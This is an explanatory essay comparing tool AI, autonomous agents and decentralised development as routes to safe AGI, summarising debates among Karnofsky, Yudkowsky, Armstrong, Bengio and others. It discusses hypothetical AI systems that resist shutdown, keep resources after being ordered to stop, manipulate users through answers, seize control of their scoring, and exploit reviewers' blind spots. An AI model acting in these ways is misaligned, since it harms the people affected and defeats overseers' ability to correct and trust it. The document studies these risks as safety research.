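# Tool AI, autonomous agents and decentralised development: how their safety compares

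## Tools, agents and decentralised development

Researchers and developers have proposed three broad ways to build very capable artificial intelligence (AI) without causing a disaster. The first is to build tools, meaning systems that give information or perform a bounded task for a person, who decides what to do with the result. The second is to build agents and try to make them safe. An agent chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal without approval of each step. The third is decentralised development, which concerns who builds AI more than what kind of system they build. Many independent parties train, hold, change or run advanced models, so that no single company, state or system dominates the rest.

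The dispute is sharpest over artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. A faulty route planner might delay its user by half an hour, but a system that can do the work of a laboratory or a ministry could do harm on the same scale as those institutions. The three proposals differ over how to prevent that harm.

### The same task under each proposal

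Suppose that a new virus starts to spread and no treatment exists. A health ministry has access to a very capable AI system.

If the system is a tool, it takes in the data on the virus and returns a ranked list of compounds, with the likely effects of each and a measure of confidence in the prediction. Chemists decide which compounds to make, doctors run trials, a regulator approves or refuses, and the ministry decides who gets the first doses. The safety comes from requiring a person to act at every step, which also slows the process. This protection depends on how carefully people review the recommendations, and an official who has already approved forty good ones may read the next less closely.

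An agent receives a goal instead of a question. It plans the research, orders reagents, runs a robotic laboratory, hires a factory, books the freight and changes the plan when a trial fails, without asking at each step. This could save weeks, and in an epidemic that would save lives. The worry is misalignment, where the system pursues outcomes its developers and users did not intend. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes an extreme illustration by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as fast as possible. Within hours, it has read the medical literature and listed millions of untested compounds. Within weeks, it has given tumours to every living person, because testing on everyone at once is the quickest way to find the requested cure.

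Under decentralised development, twenty universities, companies and hospitals in different countries each run their own model. They test different compounds, repeat one another's trials and publish the results, and local factories make whatever works. If one model ranks a useless compound first, the other groups may well catch the error, though this is less likely if all twenty models derive from the same original. No single owner can withhold the treatment or dictate its price. But twenty groups now have a system that can predict how a virus infects people, and one careless or malicious group is enough to cause harm. Some advocates therefore also want to choose which technologies spread first. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin's d/acc programme, for example, would speed up protective technologies that do not concentrate power.

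### Karnofsky's distinction

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, did much to shape the current contrast between tool and agent. The wiki of LessWrong, a discussion site, credits him with coining the term "tool AI". The interviewer Robert Wiblin now introduces him as being at the AI company Anthropic.

The idea of tool AI goes back to a conversation and emails in 2011 between Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who put the chance of a fatal AGI disaster at 10% or more. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) disagreed over whether a machine that predicts the world far better than people do must also act on its predictions. Karnofsky gave Google Maps as an example of a machine that need not. The user names a destination, and the program works out a route and shows it on a map but does not drive the car. The user can then add conditions, pick another road or ignore the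 advice.

A year later, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky turned the example into a definition. The Singularity Institute was a charity that worked on making AGI "friendly", and he objected that it assumed any AGI would be an agent. He described tool and agent as short sets of instructions that both begin by calculating, from an existing data set D, which action A would maximise some parameter P. For a route planner, D is the map and the traffic reports, and P might be an early arrival. The agent then executes A, while the tool displays A, its probable intermediate outcomes, and other actions that also score well.

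Karnofsky sketched the calculation in his emails to Tallinn. The program converts the user's request into a scoring function. It then goes through the possible actions one at a time, predicts the outcome of each from the fixed data, scores that outcome and keeps the action with the best score so far. The last line of the program reports the best action, and a programmer could turn the program into an agent by changing only that line. The only difficult part is the prediction function, which Karnofsky imagined as a human-quality method of prediction running on better hardware.

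Karnofsky thought the tool much safer, and not only because users can reject its advice. The program contains no instruction to bring about a high value of P in the world, so he saw no reason to expect a misleading report. A tool may misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but it has no goal that deception would serve. Its users can also examine and test its reasoning before they rely on it. He added that nearly all software of the time already allowed calculation to be separated from action. IBM's Watson acted as an agent when it played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could also list its candidate answers with a score for each and let someone else give the answer.

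Karnofsky's tool AI, which has no goals, differs from an oracle, which is any system restricted to answering questions. That restriction limits only the oracle's outputs, so an oracle may still have goals. Karnofsky read the Singularity Institute's discussions as describing an oracle of this kind, an agent locked in a box by people who hope to control it.

Karnofsky's critics, especially Eliezer Yudkowsky, questioned whether such a tool is possible at the level of AGI. One difficulty is in the definition itself, which assumes software whose steps programmers write and can take apart. Developers train a modern language model instead, and they cannot inspect it to find where it stops scoring options. They can still control whether its proposals are carried out, by refusing to connect it to anything that executes them. But they cannot tell from inspecting the model whether the process that produces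 those proposals is as harmless as a route search.

The line between tool and agent is also less sharp than the definition suggests, as Karnofsky acknowledged when he discussed data. His tool treats its data set, D, as fixed. If more data would help, it recommends collecting some, and a person decides. But people could drop particular review steps once those steps had proved reliable. Each change would be small and sensible, but after enough of them the system would gather data without a person's approval, and in that respect it would have become an agent.

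### Autonomy and the number of holders

How much a system may do by itself is a separate question from how many parties build and hold such systems. In the 2011 emails, for example, Karnofsky defended tools but did not think a powerful one was harmless, since it would help its user get whatever the user wanted. He worried more that a person would use it to gain control of the world than that someone would attach it to a mindless goal. He expected the tool to be safe with a well-meaning user who accepted checks and balances from other people. The display step does not address his main worry, because that danger comes from the person who holds the tool.

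Familiar software already fills all four combinations.

| | One or a few parties hold it | Many parties hold it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool** | Google Maps: one company runs the program, which displays routes | Stockfish: a free chess engine that anyone can download, change and run, and which displays moves |
| **Agent** | Watson on *Jeopardy!*: IBM's system chose its answers and gave them itself | High-frequency trading programs: many firms run their own, which place orders without a person's approval |

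"Hold" here means having the power to train, change or run the system, so merely using it does not count. Many people use Google Maps, but one company decides how it scores routes and could switch it off. No single party has that power over Stockfish, because its copies are spread among many people. The trading programs come from a reader's comment in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a 2012 discussion thread. The comment lists them with aircraft autopilots and guided missiles as evidence that people hand over decisions wherever machines are faster. Distributing a technology widely therefore does not ensure that it remains a tool.

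The two questions are logically separate, but the answer to one can affect the answer to the other. Tallinn asked Karnofsky to imagine several groups, each with its own superhuman tool. Each group would be under pressure to sabotage the others and to cut the time its machine spends waiting for a human, the pause that makes it a tool. Karnofsky agreed about these pressures, especially sabotage, but doubted that the contest would last. He thought the first reckless person to switch on such a machine would probably win, since a day's lead might be enough to develop weapons that nobody else could match. If he was right, one group could very quickly gain control even if many had started with such machines. The case for decentralisation therefore depends heavily on leads being shorter or less decisive than he thought.

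### Three components of dangerous agency

Karnofsky's definition covers what an agent does but not what makes one dangerous. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) addresses that question by breaking agency into three components, each a matter of degree, which makes the three proposals easier to compare.

Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Affordances are the actions and resources available to a system, such as internet access, money or control of machines. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is fully conscious but paralysed, may be very intelligent but has no affordances. Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system selects its outputs for the outcomes they bring about. A chess program is goal-directed because it selects moves that help it win. An image classifier trained only to match its data is not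 goal-directed. If its developers make one category count double, Bengio and colleagues would say that the classifier has acquired a preference.

They claim that a system needs all three components to pose the dangers they describe, and that removing any one would therefore deal with most kinds of loss-of-control risk. The claim rests on conceptual argument rather than experiment, allows for exceptions, and covers only dangers that come from the system's own agency. It still gives a fair way to compare proposals by which components each one removes.

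Tool AI limits a system's affordances, so that it can only display words and figures on a screen. It can still affect the world, because people act on what they read. Bengio and colleagues point out that this is true even of a system in a sealed computer environment, and that someone who runs an organisation could do the whole job remotely. Removing the execution step also does not guarantee that the system lacks goals, although Karnofsky believed that a tool would lack them. According to Bengio and colleagues, a language model that has only learned to imitate text is not goal-directed, but later training to follow instructions and please users typically gives it goals. A chatbot with no access to other systems may therefore have few affordances and still be quite goal-directed. Their own design, Scientist AI, is a predictor that is meant to have no goals, and they limit its affordances too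 because they think safety measures need redundancy.

Developers can limit the remaining component, intelligence, by making a system narrow. A model that has learned only how molecules bind to proteins may run a drug-screening robot by itself with little risk of taking over anything. Narrowing a system is thus a different way to make a safe tool, and it allows the tool a little agency. However, Bengio and colleagues warn that several narrow systems might collude.

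People who want general agents keep all three components, since an agent without them would not do the job. Safety then has to come from the agent's goals and from limits around the agent. Developers can shorten the period over which it may plan, narrow the range of its actions, or have a second system check each action before it happens. Each measure reduces a component without removing it, so safety depends on how well the measures keep working as the agent grows more capable.

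Decentralised development does not make any individual system less intelligent or goal-directed. It relies for safety on a balance of power in which no holder, human or machine, commands a large share of the total. Bengio and colleagues argue that agreements between human groups tend to last while neither side can be sure of winning a fight. Two states with nuclear weapons, for example, may keep the peace because an attack would destroy both. Such an arrangement becomes unstable once one side is confident it can destroy the other, and they doubt that people could remain evenly matched with superintelligent agents. Advocates of decentralisation can reply that people would have machines on their side too. Safety would then depend on whether those machines are roughly equal and whether they stay loyal.

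### Instrumental convergence

The usual reason for expecting an agent with a harmless goal to fight for control is instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals give an agent the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding shutdown and gaining resources. Omohundro (2008) opened with the example of a chess-playing robot that, without special precautions, would resist being turned off. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, explained that a machine whose goal is to play good chess can't play once somebody has switched it off, so staying on serves its goal. This argument doesn't assume that the machine fears death or wants power, and it applies equally to a machine whose goal is to cure a virus.

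This theoretical argument is based on what would help an agent reach its goal, rather than on observations of how existing systems behave. Philosophers have recently tested how far the reasoning holds and found problems with its strong versions.

The problem starts when Nick Bostrom, who gave the instrumental convergence thesis its standard wording, moves from the claim that certain things would help an agent reach a wide range of goals to the claim that many agents will probably pursue those things. This step is easy to miss. Thorstad separates the two claims and adds a stronger third, that agents will pursue those things far enough to permanently disempower humanity. Only the third claim supports a prediction of catastrophe. Thorstad notes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he still would not rob a bank because he cares about other things too.

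Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, adds that pursuing resources or self-improvement can delay an agent's goal. An agent whose sole aim is to bring a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible has no use for better algorithms or a stockpile of resources, because acquiring them would take time. Gallow then supposes that an agent's desires are a random draw from all possible desires and asks which choices become more likely than chance. He finds that the agent leans towards choices that leave less to luck, preserve its present desires, and leave more choices open later. He finds no general tendency to seek survival, resources or self-improvement, though in a particular case keeping options open may amount to seeking one of these.

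*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) is more favourable to the thesis. Tarsney models an agent's situation as a decision tree made up of choices, chance events and a finite set of final outcomes. The agent picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. To represent ignorance of the agent's goals, he assigns values to outcomes at random, in a way that favours no outcome in advance and rules out no assignment. An aim is convergent, roughly, if an agent with such random values is more likely than not to pursue it. Tarsney shows that power qualifies to some degree on several definitions. But no definition on which it qualifies can rank every pair of options, so in many situations the theory predicts nothing unless the agent's goals are specified. It predicts more when an agent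 has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Those are the agents people worry about, so the theory's limits are only partly reassuring.

Random goals are a weak guide to any actual system because developers train for particular ones. Thorstad thinks this training helps more than the pessimists allow. He presented Russell's scenario to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI chat model, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave the right moral reasons. This is evidence against the idea that a machine would be too literal-minded to understand what people meant. It is much weaker evidence about what an agent would do during a long task when nobody asks it that question.

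The argument applies to systems that pursue goals, and it is stronger when those systems could gain more power. It therefore covers autonomous agents, including each agent individually in a decentralised world, but would not cover a tool that really had no goals.

### Four harms

"Safer" can mean several things, and a proposal that reduces one harm may increase another. Four harms are enough to keep the comparison honest.

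Loss of control means a system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it, and they can no longer stop it or undo what it has done. In the epidemic example, the agent keeps laboratories and money after the ministry has ordered it to stop. Bengio and colleagues concentrate on this harm because it could be irreversible and, at worst, include human extinction. They admit that its likelihood is very hard to establish. Much of the disagreement between the three camps is about how much weight to give a harm that is extremely severe but whose probability is unknown.

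Misuse means that a person deliberately uses a system to hurt others, and the system may be working perfectly when this happens. A program that predicts which molecules will cure a disease can also help someone look for molecules that kill, even if it only displays its answers. Bengio and colleagues think people might misuse even their Scientist AI in this way, or turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out each reply. They conclude that technical safeguards would have to be combined with laws and treaties.

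An accident is unintended harm from an error, a fault or carelessness, where people keep the ability to intervene. For example, the system misjudges a dose, or a clerk misreads a correct one, and patients fall ill before the ministry withdraws the drug. Accidents happen with both tools and agents, but the two differ in how far an error spreads before someone notices it. Accidents are not always clearly distinct from loss of control, since a technical failure or a cut corner may be what causes people to lose control.

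Concentration of power means that a few people, a company or a state gain so much power through AI that nobody else can check them. This can happen without an AI going rogue or anyone committing a crime. If one firm owns the only system that can find treatments in an epidemic, every affected government has to accept its terms. Karnofsky had this harm in mind when he pictured a greedy owner with a perfectly obedient tool. Decentralised development addresses this harm more directly than any other, but it also puts the same capability within reach of more people who might misuse it.

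## Letting AI advise while people act

Karnofsky's tool AI works out what to do, and people carry it out. The process has six steps: a question, a search over possible answers, a ranking, an explanation, a human decision and an action. For the arrangement to be safe, each step has to guarantee something.

In the epidemic example, an official asks for a treatment. The system must turn her request into a score that reflects what the ministry wants, such as lives saved without serious side effects. Its search must find good compounds without changing anything outside the computer. It must rank them by that score, regardless of what the official would like to hear. Its explanation must include the facts that could change her mind, including the drawbacks. Someone who understands those facts must then have real power to refuse. The action must match what she approved, and the people carrying it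 out must be able to stop.

A failure at an early step affects the later ones. If the explanation omits the fact that the best compound damages the liver, the official may read all of it, approve the compound without knowing about the damage, and have her decision carried out correctly. Most objections to tool AI therefore concern the first four steps.

### Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, the charity Karnofsky had criticised. His *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) identified four parts of Karnofsky's proposed program that nobody had explained how to build: understanding what the user wanted, predicting the results of actions, finding a good plan without checking every possible one, and explaining that plan. Yudkowsky thought that an agent would look much the same inside, and that removing the instruction to act therefore solved less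 of the problem than Karnofsky supposed.

Karnofsky's program went through all possible actions, which even a route planner cannot do. Yudkowsky said he would build a route planner that estimates the remaining distance and explores the promising roads first. The faster versions of this method guarantee only a route within a known factor of the best. Rubik's Cube is harder, although anyone can check whether a series of moves solves it. By Yudkowsky's account, it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. A tool's answer therefore depends on the shortcuts it takes as well as on how it scores actions. A tool that beats the best human solutions may have to do original research and write its own programs, which is far more than a route planner does.

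Explaining a recommendation is no easier. The chess computer Deep Blue's full reason for recommending a pawn move would be a tree of billions of possible continuations. Yudkowsky argued that if a tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to verify that the protein will fold as predicted. Chemists could still make the protein and test it on cells, and they would learn a good deal without any explanation. But a country cannot test a plan this way if it can try the plan only once.

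Yudkowsky argued that an instruction to "just make suggestions" leaves open what counts as a good suggestion. He used an example from a reader, Viliam_Bur, to show that rewarding the tool for answers people understand may not solve this. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the tool tells him that he will soon die and nothing can prevent it. He despairs and kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. The patient understood the answer, and it came true. Yudkowsky did not claim that any particular failure of this kind was certain.

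Karnofsky answered in the comments on the reply. He used AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, as his example because its equations gave the two of them something precise to discuss. The program he proposed would calculate AIXI's best policy, print it in readable form and answer questions about the policy's effects. Fixed procedures that don't maximise anything would do the printing and answering. Developers would examine the policy, change the scoring rule if the policy looked destructive, and repeat until they trusted the results. They would learn from experiments instead of trying to prove the design safe before running it.

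Yudkowsky objected that AIXI has nothing to print that people could read. It predicts its own future sense data by combining a huge number of programs, and nobody knows what the parts of those programs represent. Even people who ask only about a plan's effects are assuming that the system can pick out the effects that matter. He imagined two ways to get his grandmother out of a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. The system can't list every effect, because the list would never end, but a shorter list might leave out the loss of the music, which she would care about.

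These problems sounded very hard to Karnofsky too, but he thought ordinary software had repeatedly overcome them. Google Maps calculates in a way its users would not recognise, but they can see on its map what it predicts and why. Yudkowsky countered with the winning entry in a million-dollar contest to improve Netflix's film recommendations. It blended 107 algorithms, and he doubted that anyone could say why it recommended a given film. Karnofsky suspected that its makers had good ways to find out. He asked for examples of existing software that developers had needed to prove safe in advance, and another commenter named cryptographic libraries and the space shuttle's navigation code.

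Neither man settled the matter, but the examples suggest where each is right. Examining and adjusting works well when mistakes are easy to see and do little harm, as with a bad route, but badly when a fault can go unnoticed for years, as in cryptography, or when the first failure destroys the vehicle. People would ask a very capable tool both kinds of question.

### The drawback that the summary omits

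In *Tools versus agents* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who later designed safer oracles, focused on how a tool would explain its plans. He imagined someone asking a superintelligent tool to prevent human suffering. The best plan is more likely to be a long series of small steps than an option as easy to judge as "kill all humans" or "cure all diseases". The steps might include funding a particular laboratory, emailing a politician or typing a sequence of commands. Nobody could tell from these steps what the plan would achieve, so the user would depend on a summary. Armstrong concluded that writing a good summary is nearly the whole problem.

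Someone therefore has to define a good summary, and that definition can go wrong just as an agent's goal can. Suppose the rule is that people in the future would agree the summary was good. A plan to lobotomise everyone, described as a cure, might satisfy the rule because lobotomised people would agree to anything. People also cannot choose the rule by comparing sample summaries, since they do not know what the plans would do. They could practise on toy problems, but success there would not guarantee accuracy for plans that affect the whole future. Armstrong thought spot-checks were better than nothing but weak as a security measure.

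He then considered which plans would rank highly. If a plan requires people to kill Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude, they will soon become suspicious and stop. Such a plan would achieve little and so rank low, which is an advantage over an agent that could carry it out unaided. But the highest-ranked plans would then be ones that people will not want to stop, or cannot stop once they have begun. Many of those plans would also involve the tool itself, for example by having people consult it constantly or remove its restrictions, because a superintelligent system is useful for almost any purpose. Armstrong judged the tool only slightly safer than a free agent.

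Much of this depends on what the system scores. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, compared two tools in *Superintelligence 16* (2014). One searches for a message that would lead its user to produce many paperclips, while the other searches for a plan that would produce many paperclips if the user followed it. The first search favours persuasive messages. The second can give full marks to an appalling plan that nobody would accept, so disguising the plan would not raise its score. The user may still miss a harmful detail, but the search has not selected the plan for hiding it.

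Grace's second tool is close to what Karnofsky had in mind, and it avoids the most serious part of Armstrong's argument. But it is hard to preserve in practice, because a company that trains its system on whether users liked or followed the advice makes the user's reaction part of the score again, even if its engineers think of the product as a tool.

### How much review can catch

Suppose the ministry receives 10,000 recommendations in a year and 10 of them are harmful. Reviewers who catch 95% of the harmful ones let through an average of one every two years, while reviewers who catch 80% let through two a year. If each catch is independent, the chance that at least one gets through in a year is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰) for the first group and about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰) for the second. The ministry can accept either risk if it can withdraw a bad drug in time, but not if a single mistake could be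 irreversible.

With the same numbers, over-reliance can develop even among conscientious people. An official who approves everything unread will be right 99.9% of the time. Reading each recommendation for ten minutes would take about 1,670 hours, or 42 working weeks of 40 hours, to find ten bad ones. If careful reviewers also wrongly reject 5% of the good recommendations, they will block about 500 of them, and fewer than 2% of all their rejections will be justified. Colleagues may start to treat the reviewers as an obstacle, and reviewers may stop objecting unless they are certain. The share of bad recommendations they catch can then fall from 95% towards 80%, even if the tool and the rules stay the same.

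Managers can watch for this by planting known bad recommendations among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers catch. But they can plant only flaws they have thought of. Suppose reviewers catch 99% of obvious flaws and 10% of subtle ones, and 19 in 20 planted flaws are obvious. The measured detection rate will be about 95%. If the real recommendations contain ten flaws, all subtle, about nine will still get through. A second reviewer with the same weakness would reduce that only to about eight, even if the two worked independently.

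A strong search can produce this mixture even without any intention to deceive. If the score depends on reviewers' approval, candidates with obvious flaws do badly, while those with subtle flaws survive. The more candidates the system tries, the more likely it is to find one whose flaws the reviewers will miss.

A search can favour overrated options even if approval plays no part in the score. Suppose a fault in the system's predictions makes it wildly overrate one compound in a million. A chemist who asks about twenty compounds will probably never encounter the fault, but a search through several million will probably find an overrated compound and rank it first. A better search therefore needs better prediction or better checking, and it may remove the cases that are easiest to check.

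Checking works best when an answer is hard to find but easy to verify. A mathematician can check each line of a proof without trusting whoever found it, and a laboratory can test whether a compound kills a virus in a dish. It is much harder to check a claim about how a new policy will affect a country over thirty years. Grace also pointed out in *Superintelligence 15* (2014) that a system can warn people about a feature of the future only if it predicts that they might dislike it. If its model of their values contains an error it has not detected, its description may leave out something they would have objected to.

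### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

Bostrom compared four kinds of system in *Superintelligence* (2014).

| Type | What it does | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Answers questions and does nothing else | Asks, then decides how to use the answer |
| Genie | Carries out a high-level command, then waits for another | Gives each command |
| Sovereign | Acts in the world towards goals that may be long-term | Sets it going |
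| Tool | Does a job without being designed for goal-directed behaviour | Usually directs it throughout |

According to Grace's summary, Bostrom thought it less obvious than it seems that oracles are safer than genies, and genies safer than sovereigns. He did think a genie looked more dangerous than an oracle. Anyone planning to confine a genie might do better to deny it access to the world and ask for blueprints instead. But any of these systems could more or less do the work of the others, since an oracle can explain how to build a genie, and a genie can be told to answer a question. A genie or sovereign might also describe what it will do before doing it, which gives people a chance to object. An oracle may depend heavily on the judgment of the one person who asks the questions.

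Tools have no goals by design, but Bostrom doubted that this would be enough to make them safe. A powerful tool would work by searching, and according to SuperSummary's study guide *Plot Summary*, he argued that the search could find dangerous solutions or develop unplanned agent-like behaviour. He thought an explicit agent structure could make a superintelligence more predictable and transparent. Designers who state a goal at least know where to look for it. This helps only if they can write the goal down and the system keeps to it, and neither is easy to ensure.

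Grace questioned the assumption about search. A tool might hear a person's plan and describe its main consequences, choosing its words for their accuracy and not for their effects. It might produce the description by transforming the data, without trying out many candidates. She also separated two qualities that the four names mix together: how far a system pursues goals, and how much say people keep while it works. A program that continually turns scientific papers into readable books might run unsupervised for months without pursuing any outcome, while an oracle with goals might answer only one question at a time under close supervision.

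### Forecasts that bring themselves about

An answer can influence events even if it contains no advice. Suppose a central bank publishes an AI system's estimate of the chance of a run, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money. If the forecast is below 50%, most depositors stay calm and the chance of a run is 20%. If the forecast is higher, they panic and the chance rises to 95%.

A forecaster is calibrated if events it rates at 20% happen 20% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. In this case both 20% and 95% are calibrated, because announcing either one creates the conditions that make it correct, so the system cannot use accuracy alone to choose which to announce.

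A common way to score forecasts is by squared error, the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the run happens and 0 if it does not, and a lower score is better. A forecast of 20% has an expected error of 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16, while a forecast of 95% has an expected error of 0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95² = 0.0475. The higher forecast scores better because it makes the outcome easier to predict. A system that chose its forecasts to minimise this error would therefore announce the 95% forecast, which would cause depositors to lose their savings even though it was honest and accurate.

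The system can do this without any goal involving banks, even if every safeguard in the review process works. An auditor would find its record excellent. The problem arises because the system chooses forecasts by the score they will earn after people have read them. A system trained only to fit a fixed set of past data, which its own forecasts did not influence, cannot raise its training score this way. It may still learn to do so if developers keep updating it on the results of published forecasts.

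*Underspecification of Oracle AI* concludes that the safest oracle would ignore all effects of its own predictions. Developers are unlikely to get such an oracle by default, because good performance on past questions does not reveal whether a system would take those effects into account. The post adds that nobody yet knows how to design training that makes this kind of oracle more likely. Bengio's Scientist AI is one attempt to design such training.

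### Armstrong's two oracles

Armstrong himself proposed changing what the oracle can gain from its answer. In *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017) argued that most oracles would have a motive to manipulate their users through their answers, and offered two designs to prevent this. *Oracle paper*, a post about the work, compares the task to cryptography: Alice wants a useful answer from her oracle without letting an eavesdropper, Eve, receive key information.

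The counterfactual oracle answers as if nobody will read what it writes. A random event sometimes hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the outcome, compares it with the hidden answer and gives the reward. The oracle receives no reward for accuracy when people read the answer, so it does best by predicting what will happen if the answer stays hidden.

This removes the incentive to predict the bank run, because an alarming forecast can no longer cause a run when it is scored. Suppose the chance of a run is 20% when no forecast is published, just as it is after a low forecast. A forecast of 20% still has an expected squared error of 0.16, but a forecast of 95% now has an expected squared error of 0.2 × 0.05² + 0.8 × 0.95² = 0.7225.

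The drawback is that the oracle's answer describes what would happen if nobody read it. If the ministry asks how many people the virus will kill, the answer may be 50,000, because in the hidden case nobody acts on the warning. The ministry reads the figure, closes schools and sees 5,000 deaths. The forecast was useful as a warning but a poor guide to how many hospital beds to prepare. Asking the oracle what will happen once the ministry follows its advice makes no sense, because in the hidden case nobody has read that advice.

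The low-bandwidth oracle lets people read every answer but limits how much it can tell them. For example, it might choose one compound from a list of eight that chemists have already judged safe to test, which conveys only three bits of information (2³ = 8). It can't write a persuasive essay or slip in the instructions for a machine, so the worst it can do is pick the worst of the eight. But it also can't propose a ninth, so people have to think of the right answer before they ask. The limit doesn't prevent self-fulfilling forecasts either. If an oracle can say only "run" or "no run" about a bank, and is rewarded after depositors have heard its answer, it still gets more reward by predicting a run and causing the panic.

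Small answers can also convey a lot when combined, since twenty yes-or-no replies can form more than a million different messages (2²⁰). Armstrong therefore limited both designs to single episodes, as he explained in *Contest* (2019), a post offering $1,000 for good questions to ask such oracles. The oracle receives its reward before the episode ends, answers no further questions during it, and has no stake in later episodes. This should remove any reason to give a worse answer now to gain influence later. It also rules out the long conversations in which people usually work out what they want to ask. Armstrong still expected both oracles to do a surprising amount of good work.

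Having the right incentives on paper does not make either design secure. A commenter in *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* asked how anyone would build containment and automatic scoring to withstand a superintelligence. An oracle that cares about its reward might do better by seizing control of the scoring than by answering well. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* adds that much of an oracle's safety depends on which hidden world it imagines, how the model represents that world internally, and whether other oracles are answering at the same time. The versions that developers have some idea how to build are less safe than certain others they do not know how to build. On the available arguments, the two oracles are best suited to narrow questions whose outcomes a machine can measure soon and reliably.

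### Misuse of a tool without goals

Every safeguard described so far protects well-meaning users from a system that might mislead them, but none stops a user with a harmful aim. If he asks how to change a virus so that existing vaccines fail, a tool that works perfectly interprets his request correctly, searches well, ranks the options accurately and explains the drawbacks. The decision to act is then his, so human control does not prevent the harm he intends.

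*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, acknowledged that owners could use oracles for selfish or destructive ends and that some answers might be dangerous in themselves. Bostrom saw the same risks even in an oracle that works as intended. According to a reader's outline of his chapter, *From Superintelligence*, he also thought an oracle could give its operator a decisive strategic advantage while offering little protection against foolish use.

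People could therefore cause a catastrophe using a machine that does no planning. The user can supply the goal, the patience and the judgment about when to hide, and the tool can supply the scientific or military skill the user lacks. People chose the target and planned the operation for Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges. A general tool could help with many more kinds of attack and might reduce the number of experts needed for each.

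When AI only advises and a person must act, an attacker still faces some obstacles. He must buy materials, find a laboratory and do the work, or persuade others to do it, and the police could notice any of these steps. He can also direct only a limited number of projects at once. These obstacles matter most when the plan needs a large organisation, and much less when knowledge was what the attacker lacked or when the user already runs a state and commands its police.

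Bostrom considered an oracle that refuses to answer when it predicts that the answer would lead to disaster. This conflicts with the counterfactual design, because an oracle that answers as though nobody will read its answer cannot also take into account what the reader will do with it. A second system could screen the questions and answers, but its designers would have to make it consider the consequences of answers, which they had designed the oracle to ignore. A user who controls both systems could also turn off the screening.

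## Why developers give AI systems more autonomy

Even a tool that worked exactly as Karnofsky hoped would offer little protection if developers soon turned it into an agent. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern expects them to do so. He argues that agents have an economic advantage, because customers want things done and an agent does them. He also argues that agents are more intelligent, because an agent can choose its own data, experiments and computation, and so learns and predicts better than a tool.

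The intelligence argument matters more for safety. If agents are more intelligent as well as faster, a cautious health ministry that uses a tool instead has to accept worse answers, not just some delay.

### What customers pay for

Gwern argues that people want results, and that advice is only a substitute for them. A driver who asks for a route wants to arrive, and would often prefer not to drive at all. An investor wants a profit, and can't use advice on which share to hold for the next few microseconds, because it takes several seconds to read. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly says that AI companies build agents because users want them and they make business sense.

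Keeping a person involved can also add mistakes. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of a computer. According to Gwern, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from moves that several programs suggested. From about 2007, human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square. Chess players could tell when human judgment had stopped helping because every game has a clear result, which is rarely true of health policy.

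### How human review limits speed

Suppose human review takes a fraction h of the time a job originally needed, and AI makes the rest of the job s times as fast. The whole job then becomes 1/(h + (1 − h)/s) times as fast. However large s becomes, this speedup can't exceed 1/h, a limit computer engineers know as Amdahl's law. If review took half the original time, automating everything else can at most double the speed, and if it took a tenth, the limit is ten times.

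The same formula shows why the pressure to remove reviewers grows as AI improves. Suppose review takes up 10% of the time spent on a job. Before automation, dropping the review makes the job about 1.1 times as fast. Once AI does the other 90% a hundred times faster, while review takes as long as before, the job takes 10.9% of its original time, and review accounts for more than nine-tenths of that. Dropping the review now makes the job about 12 times as fast.

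The limit assumes that each review takes as long as it used to and that the next step has to wait for it. A company can hire more reviewers to finish more jobs a week, though each job still waits just as long for review. It can also check only the riskiest decisions. An hour's review hardly matters in a drug trial that lasts six months, but it would rule out high-frequency trading. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. Gwern was not surprised, because he thought no firm in that business could stay profitable with many people in its decision loops. Autonomy is profitable there because trading is so fast, which also leaves people very little time to step in.

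### Learning by choosing data and experiments

In the intelligence argument, Gwern counts many of a system's choices as actions, such as which part of an image to examine closely, how long to keep computing, which examples to train on, how to design its own network, or which experiment to run next.

A system that chooses each experiment based on earlier results can need far fewer of them. Suppose researchers want to find the lowest dose of a compound that stops a virus, to within a thousandth of the possible range, and every higher dose also works. If they picked doses at random, they would need on the order of 1,000 tests. A system that picks each dose after seeing the previous result can halve the remaining range every time, so it needs only ten tests (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Statisticians have proved reductions of this size only for simple problems, but in many other problems too, the most informative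 test depends on what the earlier ones showed.

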